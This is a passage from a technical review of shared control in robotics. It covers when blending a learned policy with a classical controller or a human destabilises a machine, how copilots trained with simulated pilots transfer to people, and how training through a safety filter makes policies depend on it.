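The proof constructs the policy by choosing K₂. Since B has full rank, K₂ can give the policy's closed-loop matrix A − BK₂ any entries. If one quantity affects another under the partner, K₂ is chosen so that the second affects the first under the policy, and the other entries cancel whatever would complicate the blend. Alone, the policy is stable however strong this effect is, because there is no feedback between the two quantities. Blending the controllers lets each quantity affect the other, and the resulting feedback loop is unstable if the policy's effect is strong enough.

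The platform can be unstable even when the policy's weight is tiny. If the policy's spill is S instead of 2, the eigenvalues of the blend are 0.5 ± √(2S·w(1 − w)). At w = 0.01, any S above about 12.6 makes the platform unstable.

For a partner that has no spill but shrinks some errors faster than others, Li and colleagues use a policy whose closed-loop matrix is a multiple of [[1, 1], [−1, −1]]. This policy makes the two errors equal and opposite after one step, and they cancel to zero after the second. In the blend, the partner shrinks the errors unequally, which keeps them from cancelling fully, and the blend is unstable if the multiple is large enough.

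A stable policy stays stable when blended with a partner that shrinks every error by the same factor, say 0.5. Each eigenvalue of the blend is then a weighted average of 0.5 and one of the policy's eigenvalues, so it stays below 1 in size. The theorem as printed excludes only a factor of exactly zero, so its claim is false for other stable factors, although the proof does leave them out. The mistake matters little to the argument of Li and colleagues, but the exception is useful to a designer who can choose the partner.

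### Machines with fewer inputs

The condition on B is restrictive. A motor that pushes a cart has to control two quantities, position and speed, through one input. *On Topological Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Feedback Gains* (Bu, Mesbahi and Mesbahi, 2019) shows that the set of stabilising gains is convex in this case, so every fixed blend of two stabilising linear controllers is stable on such a cart.

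With three quantities this is no longer true. Their counterexample is a machine in which the command sets the rate of change of acceleration. The characteristic polynomials of its two closed loops (whose roots decide stability) are

λ³ + 5λ² + 5λ + 24 and λ³ + λ² + λ + 0.9

A cubic λ³ + pλ² + qλ + r with positive coefficients is stable in continuous time exactly when pq exceeds r. The first controller is stable because pq is 25 and r is 24, and the second because pq is 1 and r is 0.9. Their equal blend has p = q = 3 and r = 12.45, so pq is only 9 and the blend is unstable. The same happens whenever the first controller's share is between about 0.007 and 0.937. Both controllers are close to instability on their own, which a designer would normally avoid.

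Controllers may also have memory, such as a running estimate of the wind. Zheng, Furieri and colleagues (2019) note in *System-level, Input-output and New Parameterizations of Stabilizing Controllers, and Their Numerical Computation* that the set of stabilising controllers is also not convex when controllers can have memory, and that it is easy to find two stabilising controllers whose average is unstable.

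### Switching too quickly

The danger remains even without intermediate weights. Suppose the platform alternates between the policy and the partner at each step, so that w is always 1 or 0. Starting from an error of 10 centimetres in b, the errors in a and b are 20 and 5 centimetres after the policy's step, then 10 and 42.5 after the partner's. Two steps later, the error in b is about 191 centimetres. In the long run, each pair of steps multiplies the error by about 4.49, so it grows faster than under the equal blend.

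The cause is the temporary growth under each controller. The policy turns an error in b into a larger one in a, and the partner takes over just in time to turn that into a still larger one in b. If each controller keeps control for longer, the growth has time to die away:

| Steps before each switch | Factor over one turn of each controller |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.49 |
| 2 | 4.12 |
| 3 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 1.008 |
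| 5 | 0.39 |

A minimum time between switches is called a dwell time. Here, a dwell time of five steps guarantees stability even if the turns are irregular, because any turn of five steps or more reduces the platform's distance from its target by at least 37%. The distance can still more than double early in a turn, so stability doesn't guarantee that the platform avoids a nearby wall.

A safety filter can't wait five steps before it intervenes, but it can keep control for longer once it does. If the partner keeps control of the platform for at least six steps after every takeover, the distance shrinks by at least a fifth over each cycle, however briefly the policy had control before.

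Gradual handovers can also pass through unstable weights in this example. If the weight closes half the remaining gap at each step, as in BlenDAgger, a change from 1 to 0 takes the values 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 along the way, all of which are unstable. One such handover does limited damage, but the damage from frequent handovers could accumulate.

### When mixing is harmless

A Lyapunov function gives each state a number, like an energy, that is zero at the intended state and positive everywhere else. This number falls at every step. If the same function falls under both controllers, it is a common Lyapunov function.

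The usual choice of function is quadratic, such as a² + b², which is bowl-shaped. If the machine responds linearly to its command, the blend's next state is the weighted average of the two controllers' next states. The value of a bowl-shaped function at a weighted average of two points is never higher than the same weighted average of its values at those points. So if the function falls under both controllers, it also falls under any blend of them. This holds even if the weight changes at every step or depends on the state, and even if the controllers are nonlinear.

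The platform shows how this differs from stability at fixed weights. Replace the 2 in both loops by a smaller number c:

| c | Largest eigenvalue at any fixed weight | Factor per two steps when alternating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

At c = 0.9, every fixed blend is stable, but alternating between the controllers makes the error grow by 26% every two steps. Finding that each fixed weight is stable therefore does not show that the platform stays stable when the weight varies. Below c = 0.75, a² + b² is a common Lyapunov function, so no sequence of weights can destabilise the platform.

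The same gap exists for the cart with one input. Suppose one rule makes the next error 1.8 times the current error minus 0.9 times the previous one, and a second rule replaces 1.8 with −1.8. Each rule is stable, and so is every fixed blend, but if the rules are used on alternate steps, the error grows almost fivefold every two steps. All blending and switching is safe only when there is a single quantity and a single input, because the size of the error is then a common Lyapunov function for any two stabilising linear controllers.

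A common function can be hard to find, and Jäger and colleagues point out that requiring one function to cover every situation leads to overcautious estimates of where a controller is stable. If a search finds no such function, the machine may still be stable under the changes that actually occur. The alternative is to use a separate function for each controller and either prove that the active function's value falls at each switch or enforce a dwell time long enough for it to fall.

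Another safeguard is to keep the two controllers' commands close together. Cheng and colleagues assume that the policy's command never differs from the classical controller's by more than a fixed amount C. The blend then acts like the classical controller with a disturbance of at most wC. For the wheelchair whose partner removes a fifth of the error per step, C = 2 centimetres and w = 0.5 would leave a lasting error of at most 5 centimetres. Li and colleagues object that the gap may grow without limit far from the target, and that blending two similar controllers has little point. The first objection is stronger, because small corrections can be useful, as they were in the residual policies for robot hands and insertion tasks.

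For linear machines, a designer can also avoid the problem by mixing the controllers' Youla parameters instead of their commands. The Youla parameterisation, which Zheng and colleagues review, describes every stabilising linear controller by a stable system Q, and every stable Q gives a stabilising controller. An average of stable systems is stable, so averaging the Qs of two stabilising controllers gives another stabilising controller.

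This is easiest to see with a machine that is stable without control. The controller uses a model to predict the machine's response and subtracts the prediction from the measured response. If the model is exact, the subtraction cancels the effect of the controller's own commands and leaves only outside disturbances. Q acts on that difference, so its output never feeds back into its input and can't build up. If the model is inexact, some of the command does feed back, and the guarantee weakens.

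Li and colleagues also cite a 2002 result by Hespanha and Morse that switching among stabilising linear controllers is safe if the designer uses the same parameterisation to implement them suitably. They add that combining controllers this way remained an open problem for combinations that include a neural network.

### From the worst case to real controllers

In Theorem 1, the weight and the partner are fixed first, and a policy is then chosen to make the combination fail. This proves that no weight is safe with every stabilising policy, but it doesn't establish how many policies are dangerous. Training doesn't search for such policies. A policy rewarded for staying near its target would normally learn not to turn a 10-centimetre error into a 20-centimetre one, so competent training is unlikely to produce the platform's controllers.

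Milder spills are common, however. For example, a heading error becomes a sideways error as a wheelchair rolls forward, and a controller that steers back towards the line turns the sideways error into a change of heading. Although the theorem is about linear controllers, it also has some bearing on neural networks, because close to the target a smooth network behaves roughly like a linear controller whose gains are the network's slopes.

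Instability of this kind is also not the obvious explanation for the failures in blending experiments. In the trials by Zhou and colleagues, the suspected problem with the equal blend was that the two commands cancelled each other, which is more like the obstacle example than the matrix example.

Under the theorem, engineers cannot certify a blend by testing each controller alone or by relying on a low weight. Li and colleagues responded with an algorithm that lowers the policy's weight during operation. An engineer who has a linear model and both sets of gains can check the eigenvalues at every weight and use standard software to search for a common quadratic Lyapunov function. If the partner is a person, there is no K₁ to put into the calculation, and gains estimated for one person may be wrong for the next.

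## What happens when the person sharing control changes?

A copilot that learns by trial and error has to learn while somebody else is also steering. Ideally this would be the person it will later assist, but the training takes too long. Schaff and Walter (2020) trained each of their copilots for 100 million steps in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*. One of their tasks was Lunar Lander, a video game that runs at 50 frames per second, so a human pilot would have had to play for 23 days without a break.

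Researchers usually train the copilot with a simulated pilot, a program that issues commands in the person's place, and bring in people only to test the result. The copilot's partner therefore changes after training.

### Building a simulated pilot

Reddy and colleagues built three simulated pilots for Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Their copilot does not observe the flags' position, so it has to infer the landing site from the pilot's commands.

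They started with a near-optimal pilot that had access to the flags' position, and corrupted its output in two ways. The laggy pilot imitates slow reactions by repeating its previous command with probability 0.85 at each step, so a command lasts about 6.7 steps on average, or 0.13 seconds. The noisy pilot issues a random command with probability 0.3, as a person might by pressing the wrong key. They also wrote a cruder "sensor pilot", which fires the side thruster that pushes towards the flags and never uses the main engine. It crashes every time it flies alone, but its commands show the copilot where to go.

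Beginners' mistakes follow patterns. To capture these, Schaff and Walter collected 100 episodes of Lunar Lander from nine participants and trained one neural network per participant to predict that person's command from the state of the game. They switched between these imitation pilots about once every thousand steps while training the copilot. On their own, the networks landed successfully 0.3% of the time and crashed in nearly all other episodes, but their errors resembled human errors, which Schaff and Walter considered valuable for training.

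### Early experiments with copilots

Reddy and colleagues' copilot predicts the future reward of each possible command, discards commands that score too far below the best, and executes the remaining one closest to the pilot's. A tolerance between 0 and 1 sets how far below the best a command can score. At 0 the copilot always executes the highest-scoring command, and at 1 it always executes the pilot's. They write the tolerance as α, but it isn't a blending weight, because the copilot selects one command instead of averaging several.

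In simulation, the best tolerance was 0 for the sensor pilot and about 0.5 for the laggy and noisy pilots. This makes sense, since the sensor pilot's commands are useful to the copilot as hints but disastrous when followed directly. Reddy and colleagues also paired copilots with pilots they hadn't trained with. The sensor pilot succeeded in 46% of episodes with its own copilot, 10% with the noisy pilot's and none with the laggy pilot's. The laggy pilot, however, succeeded in 29–38% of episodes with every copilot, including one trained with no pilot. With 100 episodes per pairing, the differences within that range could be chance.

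Schaff and Walter's copilot adds a correction to the pilot's command. Training rewards it for not crashing and penalises large corrections, and it has no information about the pilot's goal. They trained one copilot with each kind of pilot and tested every combination in 1,000 simulated episodes. Each cell gives the success rate, then the crash rate:

| Copilot's training pilot | With laggy pilot | With noisy pilot | With imitation pilots |
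|---|---|---|---|
| No copilot | 39%, 57% | 20%, 79% | 0.3%, 99.6% |
| Laggy | 55%, 40% | 49%, 50% | 0.9%, 98.8% |
| Noisy | 83%, 7% | 87%, 4% | 15%, 48% |
| Imitation | 62%, 29% | 60%, 16% | 0.3%, 1.5% |

The laggy pilot did much better with the copilot trained with the noisy pilot than with its own. Schaff and Walter suspect that the noisy pilot's erratic flying gave its copilot more varied experience. But only the copilot trained with imitation pilots could reliably keep imitation pilots from crashing, and the same was true in a simulated drone task. They concluded that the training pilot has to be "similar enough" to the pilots the copilot will assist.

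That conclusion rests on the crash rates. Measured by success rate, the copilot trained with the noisy pilot was the best partner for all three kinds of pilot in Lunar Lander. Training a copilot with the pilot it will assist does not guarantee useful help either. In the drone task, the copilot trained with the laggy pilot cut that pilot's crash rate from 23% to 1%, but it also cut the success rate from 68% to 6%, because it steadied the drone so forcefully that the pilot seldom reached the target.

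Sixteen people then played Lunar Lander with the copilot trained on imitation pilots, and on average they succeeded 90% of the time. The imitation pilots had managed 0.3% with the same copilot. People probably did better because they could see where the spacecraft was drifting and correct it, which the imitation pilots did badly. The simulated pairings were therefore a poor guide to how well people would do. Schaff and Walter compared this copilot only with a placebo that did nothing, so the noisy pilot's copilot might have suited people even better.

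Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, trained a copilot without using a pilot during training. They trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps, on commands from an expert program. In use, the copilot adds noise to the pilot's command and then uses the model to remove it, which moves the command towards something the expert might have done. The "forward diffusion ratio" γ sets how much noise to add. At γ = 0 the pilot's command is unchanged, and at γ = 1 the noise wipes it out, so the result is a sample of expert behaviour.

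In simulation, success rose with γ up to a peak and then fell. The copilot has no access to the goal, so at high γ it flies well but to the wrong place. In one task, the pilot always wanted the left-hand of two goals, but with γ near 1, half the trajectories went to the right-hand goal.

Even when the copilot is trained without a pilot, its effect depends on who the pilot is. In Lunar Lander, assistance at γ = 0.4 raised the laggy pilot's success from 21% to 75%. The copilot raised the success of 17 human players from 2% to 32%, but they still crashed 61% of the time. In a simulated task of pushing a block to a goal, assistance at γ = 0.2 raised the laggy pilot's success from 42% to 74% but lowered the expert's from 99% to 95%. The demonstrations must also include what the pilot wants to do, or the copilot will steer the pilot away from it.

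### Gears, nuts and pegs

*Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) moved this approach from games to a real robot arm. It used three assembly tasks with clearances under a millimetre: fitting a gear onto a shaft between other gears, turning a nut onto a bolt by at least 180 degrees, and inserting a peg into a hole. The pilot moves a small replica arm by hand, and the robot follows.

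Sha and colleagues simulate the pilot with a k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) method instead of a neural network. The simulated pilot stores less than five minutes of recorded human operation, which may include failed attempts. At each decision, it finds the stored commands that best match the gripper's present position, orientation and opening. It picks one at random, favouring the closest matches, and replays the next 5 to 15 commands from that recording. A copilot that is still learning will often push the robot into states that the recordings don't cover. A network trained on so little data may respond erratically there, whereas the kNN pilot still issues commands that a person once gave. Sha and colleagues also add bursts of smooth random noise so that the copilot encounters more situations than the recordings contain.

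The copilot is a residual policy. It receives the pilot's command along with the robot's and objects' positions, and adds a small correction to the position, rotation and grip. The correction always acts at full strength (w = 1 in this report's notation), and only the pilot changes. Training rewards success and penalises dropped objects, excessive contact force and large corrections. Before training, the simulator's friction and control settings were adjusted until it reproduced real motions.

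To see how the copilot copes with unfamiliar pilots, Sha and colleagues tested it in simulation with five different ones, for 1,000 trials per combination. The table gives average progress on each task without and then with the copilot, where 1 means complete:

| Pilot in the test | Gear | Peg | Nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN (used in training) | 0.87, 1.00 | 0.85, 0.99 | 0.16, 0.81 |
| Expert | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.99, 0.93 | 0.61, 0.74 |
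| Laggy | 0.97, 0.99 | 0.94, 0.92 | 0.49, 0.65 |
| Noisy | 0.92, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.92 | 0.24, 0.69 |
| Imitation | 0.84, 0.97 | 0.71, 0.83 | 0.03, 0.21 |

These scores measure progress, not success rates. For the gear and the peg, progress is the share of a 15-centimetre distance that the gripper has closed, so a score of 0.92 means that an average of 1.2 centimetres remains, but success requires an error below 2.5 millimetres. The nut task is more informative because its scores measure the rotation still missing and leave more room for improvement.

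Sha and colleagues describe the copilot as robust to a mismatch between pilots, and it helps in most of the cases they report. But it slightly worsens the expert's results on the gear and peg tasks, as Yoneda and colleagues' copilot did with their expert.

In the user study on the real arm, twelve novices did either the gear or the peg task, and four experienced operators did the nut task, alternating between assisted and unassisted trials. All 16 were male students. Success improved on every task, by up to 30% for the nut, and participants reported a lower workload, but the nut result comes from only 20 trials per method. Participants received written instructions to make coarse movements and leave fine corrections to the copilot, so they had started adapting to it before the first trial.

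Novices on the gear task also tried a copilot trained with an imitation pilot, and did worse with it than with the kNN pilot's copilot. However, the imitation pilot's copilot had learned little in training. In simulation it lowered its own training pilot's score on the gear from 0.84 to 0.70, and it made no progress with the nut. The comparison shows that a bad training pilot can ruin the training, but it doesn't test what happens when a copilot trains with a good pilot that doesn't resemble the user.

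### Does the training pilot have to resemble the user?

Schaff and Walter found that resemblance matters. Six years later, Sha and colleagues found that a copilot can work with a variety of pilots. The two results conflict less than they seem to.

One reason is that Sha and colleagues trained their expert pilot on 2,000 successful runs of the copilot with its training pilot, then corrupted the expert to make the laggy and noisy pilots. All three therefore approach the task much as it was done in the copilot's training. Only the imitation pilot came straight from human recordings, and the score on the nut with that pilot was 0.21, compared with 0.81 with the training pilot. The imitation pilot could barely do the task alone, so this is still an improvement, about as large as the laggy pilot's. But in both studies, a copilot trained with a different pilot did worst when paired with an imitation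 of real people.

The machines also differ. A spacecraft falls and a drone tips over without constant correction, so a pilot's error that the copilot can't handle soon ends in a crash. A robot arm stays where it is when the commands stop, and Sha and colleagues' arm also gives way under contact forces, which makes a clumsy push less harmful.

Copilots also differ in how much they need from the pilot. Schaff and Walter's copilot has no information about the goal and relies on the pilot for everything except staying in the air. Sha and colleagues trained theirs to complete one particular assembly and gave it the positions of the parts. They told participants in the instruction sheet that the copilot would finish the insertion once the robot was close. A copilot that can do the hardest part by itself should be less sensitive to who is steering.

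Both studies suggest that varying the training pilot's behaviour helps. The noisy pilot produced the most broadly useful copilot in Lunar Lander, and the kNN pilot had bursts of noise built in. But variety doesn't fully solve the problem. When Schaff and Walter trained a copilot with a mixture of all three pilots, the imitation pilots crashed considerably more often with it than with the copilot trained on them alone.

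Neither study varied these factors one at a time, but I think resemblance matters most when the machine is unstable and the copilot depends heavily on the pilot.

### People adapt to the assistance

All the simulated pilots follow the same rule whether or not a copilot is helping. People behave differently when a copilot helps them, which undermines the idea of changing w while holding the partner fixed.

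The wheelchair from earlier shows what can go wrong. Its distance from the line follows x' = 1.2x + u. Suppose the copilot commands −0.4x and the person commands −hx, so each step multiplies the error by

m = 1.2 − 0.4w − (1 − w)h

Suppose the person likes the wheelchair to remove four fifths of an error per step, so m = 0.2. Without a copilot, this takes h = 1. At w = 0.8, the person has only a fifth of the command and the copilot is sluggish, so the same response takes h = 3.4. If a person used to this suddenly gets full control back, m will be −2.2 until they readjust. An error of 10 centimetres becomes 22 centimetres on the other side, then 48 on the original side.

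People can also adapt by doing less. If the copilot commands −x, the person can let go of the joystick at w = 0.8 and m will still be 0.4. If w then drops to 0.1, m rises to 1.1 and the wheelchair drifts away until the person takes hold again. In both cases, someone who measured the person's gain without assistance, or at a single weight, would wrongly predict the behaviour at another weight.

There is some evidence that people shift their effort like this. In Reddy and colleagues' test with a real drone, four people had to land it on a pad with its camera facing a chosen object. On their own, they gave commands at a steady rate throughout the flight. With a copilot, they first turned the drone towards the object and then left the flying to the copilot. This was a sensible division of labour, since the copilot had no information about which object to face. But it meant that the human had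 largely stopped steering by the time the drone landed.

The sharing rule can also affect how much people steer. In Zhou and colleagues' simulated tasks, participants steered 32% of the time when their input replaced the policy's and 47% of the time when the robot averaged the two equally. On the real arm, the figures were nearly the same (44% and 45%), so the effect probably depends on the task.

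Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, argue more generally that any model of the user built into the assistance may stop being true once the assistance is running. Their earlier study had found that users explore how an assistive system behaves, work out its rules and change their input to get what they want. They propose treating the assistance as part of the machine and asking how hard the combined system is for a person to control.

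They apply this to a well-known method in which the robot infers the person's goal. It keeps a probability for each possible goal, updates the probabilities with every input, and then takes whatever action is best on average. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probabilities by the likelihood of the new input, so their logarithms add up:

ℓ_t = ℓ_{t−1} + v_t

Here ℓ is the list of log probabilities (up to a constant that doesn't affect the choice of action) and v is the evidence from the latest input. This system is called an integrator, and it never discounts old evidence, so the longer someone has pursued one goal, the more effort it takes to change it. Suppose each push towards a cup doubles the odds in its favour. After 20 pushes towards the left-hand cup, the odds are about a million to one, and a person who now wants the right-hand cup has to push towards it 20 times just to make the odds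 even.

Aronson and Short suggest multiplying the old value by a number k slightly below 1, so that old evidence fades. With k = 0.9 in this example, the odds never exceed about a thousand to one, and seven pushes are enough to reverse them no matter how long the person had been heading left.

The method also limits where the person can send the robot. Without obstacles, the robot heads for the average of the goal positions, weighted by their probabilities. If two cups stand a metre apart and one is three times as likely to be the goal, that point is 25 centimetres from the likelier cup. The person can only move this point, and the robot follows it. Aronson and Short compare this to driving a car using only the cruise control. With two cups, the person can stop the robot anywhere on the line between them but can't move it off the line. This is an analysis without an experiment, and it covers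 assistance that controls all the motion (w = 1). Blending in the person's raw command would loosen the restriction.

### Steering a policy outside its experience

A person may also use a policy for a task its designers did not plan for. *Modifying RL Policies with Imagined Actions* (Sheidlower, Aronson and Short, 2023) describes a hypothetical user whose robot arm has learned to carry cups of water without spilling. She wants to water her flowers, so she starts the carrying policy and tilts the robot's wrist herself as the arm moves. If the policy has learned to stop whenever water spills, the arm stops when she starts pouring, and all the water goes onto one flower.

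Here the person and the policy control different parts of the motion, so w is 0 for the wrist and 1 for everything else. The person moves the robot into states that never occurred in training but expects the policy to continue as usual.

Their method, Imaginary Out-of-Distribution Actions (IODA), uses a detector trained on records of the policy's normal runs to check whether the current state is unfamiliar. If it is, the program finds the most similar state in those records and gives the policy that state's observation instead of the real one. The carrying policy would receive the observation of an upright cup and keep moving.

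IODA was tested in a two-dimensional simulation where a simulated user steered sideways while the policy controlled the other direction. The user wanted to visit two points outside the area where the policy had trained, and then go to the main goal. With IODA, the user reached all three. Without it, one policy behaved erratically outside its training area, and the user reached both points only half the time. Another policy had learned not to move in its own direction outside that area, which made the detour impossible.

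Sheidlower and colleagues assume that people expect a robot in a new situation to do whatever it did in the most similar familiar situation. They hadn't yet tested this with people. Replacing the observation is also dangerous, because the policy can't react to an obstacle that is in the real state but not in the imagined one.

In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, the person brought the policy back to familiar situations. With the packet of cream cheese at least 15 centimetres from its usual place, the pretrained model π0.5 succeeded 22.9% of the time alone. When an expert user could nudge it, it succeeded more than 93% of the time with either the equal blend or the angle-based weight. Across ten other simulated tasks with altered scenes or instructions, an expert's help raised success from 15.0% to between 92.6% and 97.4%, depending on the sharing rule. The expert was active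 for at most 30% of the steps in these tasks.

The angle-based weight asks for some adaptation from the user. If θ is the angle between the person's command and the policy's, the rule is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

This weight changes steeply on either side of a right angle. At 60 degrees the policy still has 95% of the command. If both commands are equally strong and don't rotate the gripper, a person who pushes 60 degrees to the left of the policy's direction turns the robot by only about 2 degrees, and would have to push at about 94 degrees to turn it by 60. People have to learn to exaggerate their pushes. Zhou and colleagues note that users can push directly against the policy to make the robot back up.

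The benefit of assistance also depends on the person. The expert succeeded 98.8% of the time on the ten simulated tasks without help from the policy, so sharing control mainly saved time, cutting the average from 46 seconds to between 11 and 13. The 14 ordinary participants had far more to gain, because they had failed more than half the time by themselves on two tasks from the same benchmark.

Zhou and colleagues also worked with a man with quadriplegia who had long experience of controlling robots and used his shoulders to move large joysticks. In simulation, sharing control improved his success rate and made him faster. On the real arm, it made him about 15% faster with the same success rate. Yet he rated all three sharing rules as more work than steering alone, while the other participants had on average rated all three as less work. He preferred to steer alone in both settings. He'd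 had no training with the shared modes and didn't know which one was active, so he may not have had time to adapt.

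## What does a policy fail to learn when another controller corrects it?

When another controller corrects a policy's mistakes, the training data does not include the consequences those mistakes would have had. The policy can therefore keep making a mistake throughout training without penalty, and the mistake becomes apparent only when the other controller's share of control falls.

Suppose a policy drives a wheelchair that is half a metre from a wall, and earns reward for getting close to a light switch on the wall. A safety filter keeps the wheelchair at least 0.1 metres from the wall. If each command sets the speed for one second, the filter reduces any speed above 0.4 metres per second to 0.4. A policy that commands 0.6 or 1.5 metres per second therefore earns the same reward as one that commands 0.4, so training does not favour the slower command. Without the filter, either faster command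 would drive the wheelchair into the wall.

A person can hide the policy's mistakes in the same way. If someone always takes over before the wheelchair comes within 20 centimetres of the wall, there is no record of what the policy would have done that close to it.

### One step of filtered training

In each step of filtered training, the policy observes the state and proposes a command. The filter passes or changes it, the machine executes the result, and the reward depends on what the machine did. The learning algorithm then stores the state, a command, the reward and the next state. The designer has to decide whether to store the command the policy proposed or the one the machine executed.

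Suppose the wheelchair's policy proposes 0.6 and the filter reduces it to 0.4. If the algorithm stores 0.6, the record shows that a command of 0.6 moved the wheelchair 0.4 metres and earned a good reward, which is true with the filter but false without it. If the algorithm stores 0.4, the record is true with or without the filter but doesn't show what 0.6 would do, and neither record includes a collision.

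Whether to store the proposed or the executed command also depends on the algorithm. On-policy algorithms learn only from the current policy's own choices, by making successful commands more probable and unsuccessful ones less so. They must therefore store the proposed command, as Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) explain in *Safety Filtering While Training*. Off-policy algorithms can learn from any controller's commands, so they can store the executed one and treat the filter as an expert.

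Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues compared these options on two benchmarks in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Storing the executed command helped when the filter projected an unsafe command onto the nearest safe one, but hurt when the filter replaced it with a different safe command. They suggest that replacement changes the command more, so the policy would have been less likely to choose the new command on its own. They advise storing executed commands only with off-policy algorithms.

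The best results in their comparison came from a penalty on the reward whenever the filter intervened. A penalty restores some of the missing information. If it is α times the square of the correction, the wheelchair loses 0.04α for proposing 0.6, 1.21α for proposing 1.5 and nothing for proposing 0.4. (This α is the weight on a penalty and has nothing to do with sharing the command.)

A policy may come to depend on the filter, whatever the algorithm stores. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) compared several kinds of filter with on-policy and off-policy algorithms and concluded that training with a filter "always runs the risk of forming dependence". On-policy algorithms benefited more from the filter during training.

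### Taking the filter away from a drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this dependence on a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadcopter. At every step, their filter simulates the next 0.4 seconds to find a sequence of commands that keeps the drone within its limits and ends in a state from which a simple controller can keep it safe. If the policy's command doesn't allow this, the filter makes the smallest change that does.

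The drone had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds and could score at most 250 for staying close to the path. The position limits were 5% smaller than the figure-eight, so perfect tracking would break them. Filtered training passed every command through the filter, penalised the squared correction with weight α, and started each episode in a state that the filter could certify as safe. The comparison policies were trained without the filter and received a penalty β for each step outside the limits. The researchers trained five policies with each setting and tested each policy from 100 starting states, with and without the filter.

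| Training | Average return with the filter | Average return without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, β = 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| No filter, β = 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy with the highest return when the filter was active (α = 1) lost 85% of that return when the researchers removed the filter. This loss resembles the collapse of BRACE's nominal network without its residual, even though a filter normally leaves most commands unchanged.

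Larger penalties made violations rarer, but every policy in the table still broke the limits when the filter was off. These violations don't show up in the return, which measures only how well the drone follows the path. At α = 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter, but the standard deviation rose from 14 to 50 without it, so some flights went much worse.

One likely reason is that a squared penalty is tiny just above the limit. If the wheelchair's policy proposes 0.41 metres per second instead of 0.4, the penalty is only α/10,000. Training therefore does little to remove the last small excesses, and each one breaks a limit once the filter is gone.

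Policies that trained without the filter did worse when the researchers added it. They kept pushing against the limits and the filter kept stopping them, which made the flight jerky. With β = 0, the return fell from 222.1 to 200.2. Part of that fall comes from obeying limits that cut off the edges of the path, so it doesn't measure only how poorly the policy works with the filter.

On a real Crazyflie, with the filter on during the test, the policy trained with the filter at α = 1 scored 316.1 out of 375. A policy trained with no filter and no penalty scored 263.5, while one trained with no filter but a penalty for violations (β = 1) scored 311.7. In this simpler test, penalising violations during training gave nearly the same benefit as training with the filter.

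Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that a policy may become dependent on its filter, but don't consider this a problem if the filter stays on during deployment. They advise against removing it even from policies trained with a penalty.

### Why filtering need not cost performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that a filter that blocks exploration need not make a policy worse at its task while the filter is still on.

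The proof starts from the largest set of states from which some policy can keep the machine safe forever. A command is safe if it is certain to keep the machine in that set. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe command with a safe one and leaves safe commands unchanged.

With a perfect filter, the best achievable return equals that of the best safe policy. It is at least that high because the filter leaves safe commands unchanged, and no higher because every command that leaves the filter is safe, whatever the policy proposed. A policy within ε of the best return in filtered training is therefore also within ε of the best safe policy's return, provided that it runs through the same filter when deployed.

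The theorem applies only when training starts in states where safety is possible, rewards are bounded, and neither the rewards nor the machine's response changes over time. The learning algorithm must also converge, so the theorem doesn't cover a policy whose training stopped early.

The hardest condition to meet is that the filter be perfect. An overcautious filter may block commands that the best safe policy needs, while a lax one allows failures. The classical method for computing a nearly perfect filter doesn't scale beyond about six continuous quantities. Oh and colleagues tested their idea on a simulated car with more than 40 observations, so they instead trained neural networks to estimate which states were safe and to supply a backup command.

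One version of the filter relied on the network's estimate alone and allowed some violations during training. The other simulated the backup manoeuvre before accepting a command and allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. That check was reliable because a stopped car is safe, which isn't true of a drone. With either version, the car's final return matched or exceeded that of two standard methods without a filter.

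A change in operating conditions can break the assumptions even if the filter stays the same. A heavier load lengthens the wheelchair's braking distance, so a speed that was safe in training may now be unsafe, and a filter that was perfect in training would still allow it.

The theorem is consistent with the drone's collapse because it guarantees a policy's performance only while the filter is running. Policies that command 0.4, 0.6 and 1.5 metres per second are all optimal for the filtered wheelchair, and the theorem applies to each of them, including the two that would crash without the filter. A team that will never switch its filter off can rely on the theorem to the extent that the filter approximates a perfect one. If a fault could disable the filter, the team needs to test the policy without it.

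### Keeping the same filter in use

Two systems from autumn 2026 train and run a policy with the same filter. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play a game in which each tries to cross the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained the filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the playing policy through the filter.

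They also trained policies with four other methods, using the same algorithm, network and schedule but no filter, and later tested them with and without the filter. This is close to a direct test of what a policy fails to learn when it trains without the controller that will later correct it. In the symmetric game, adding the filter raised the share of games without a safety violation by up to 22.4 percentage points, but changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. None of these policies won more than 56% of its games, while the policy trained with the filter won 76.5%.

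Wu and colleagues explain that the other policies had never learned to work with the filter and kept issuing commands that it had to override. Results from the asymmetric game, in which one robot attacks and the other defends, support this. Policies trained by ending each episode at the first violation won 68.1% of their games without the filter and 46.0% with it, and were no safer. Results varied a lot between training runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a filter added late can evidently do harm.

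The filter did not prevent every violation. Even the policy trained with it committed a violation in 10% of symmetric games. On real hardware against a human opponent, that policy committed a violation in two of ten games as attacker and in one of ten as defender.

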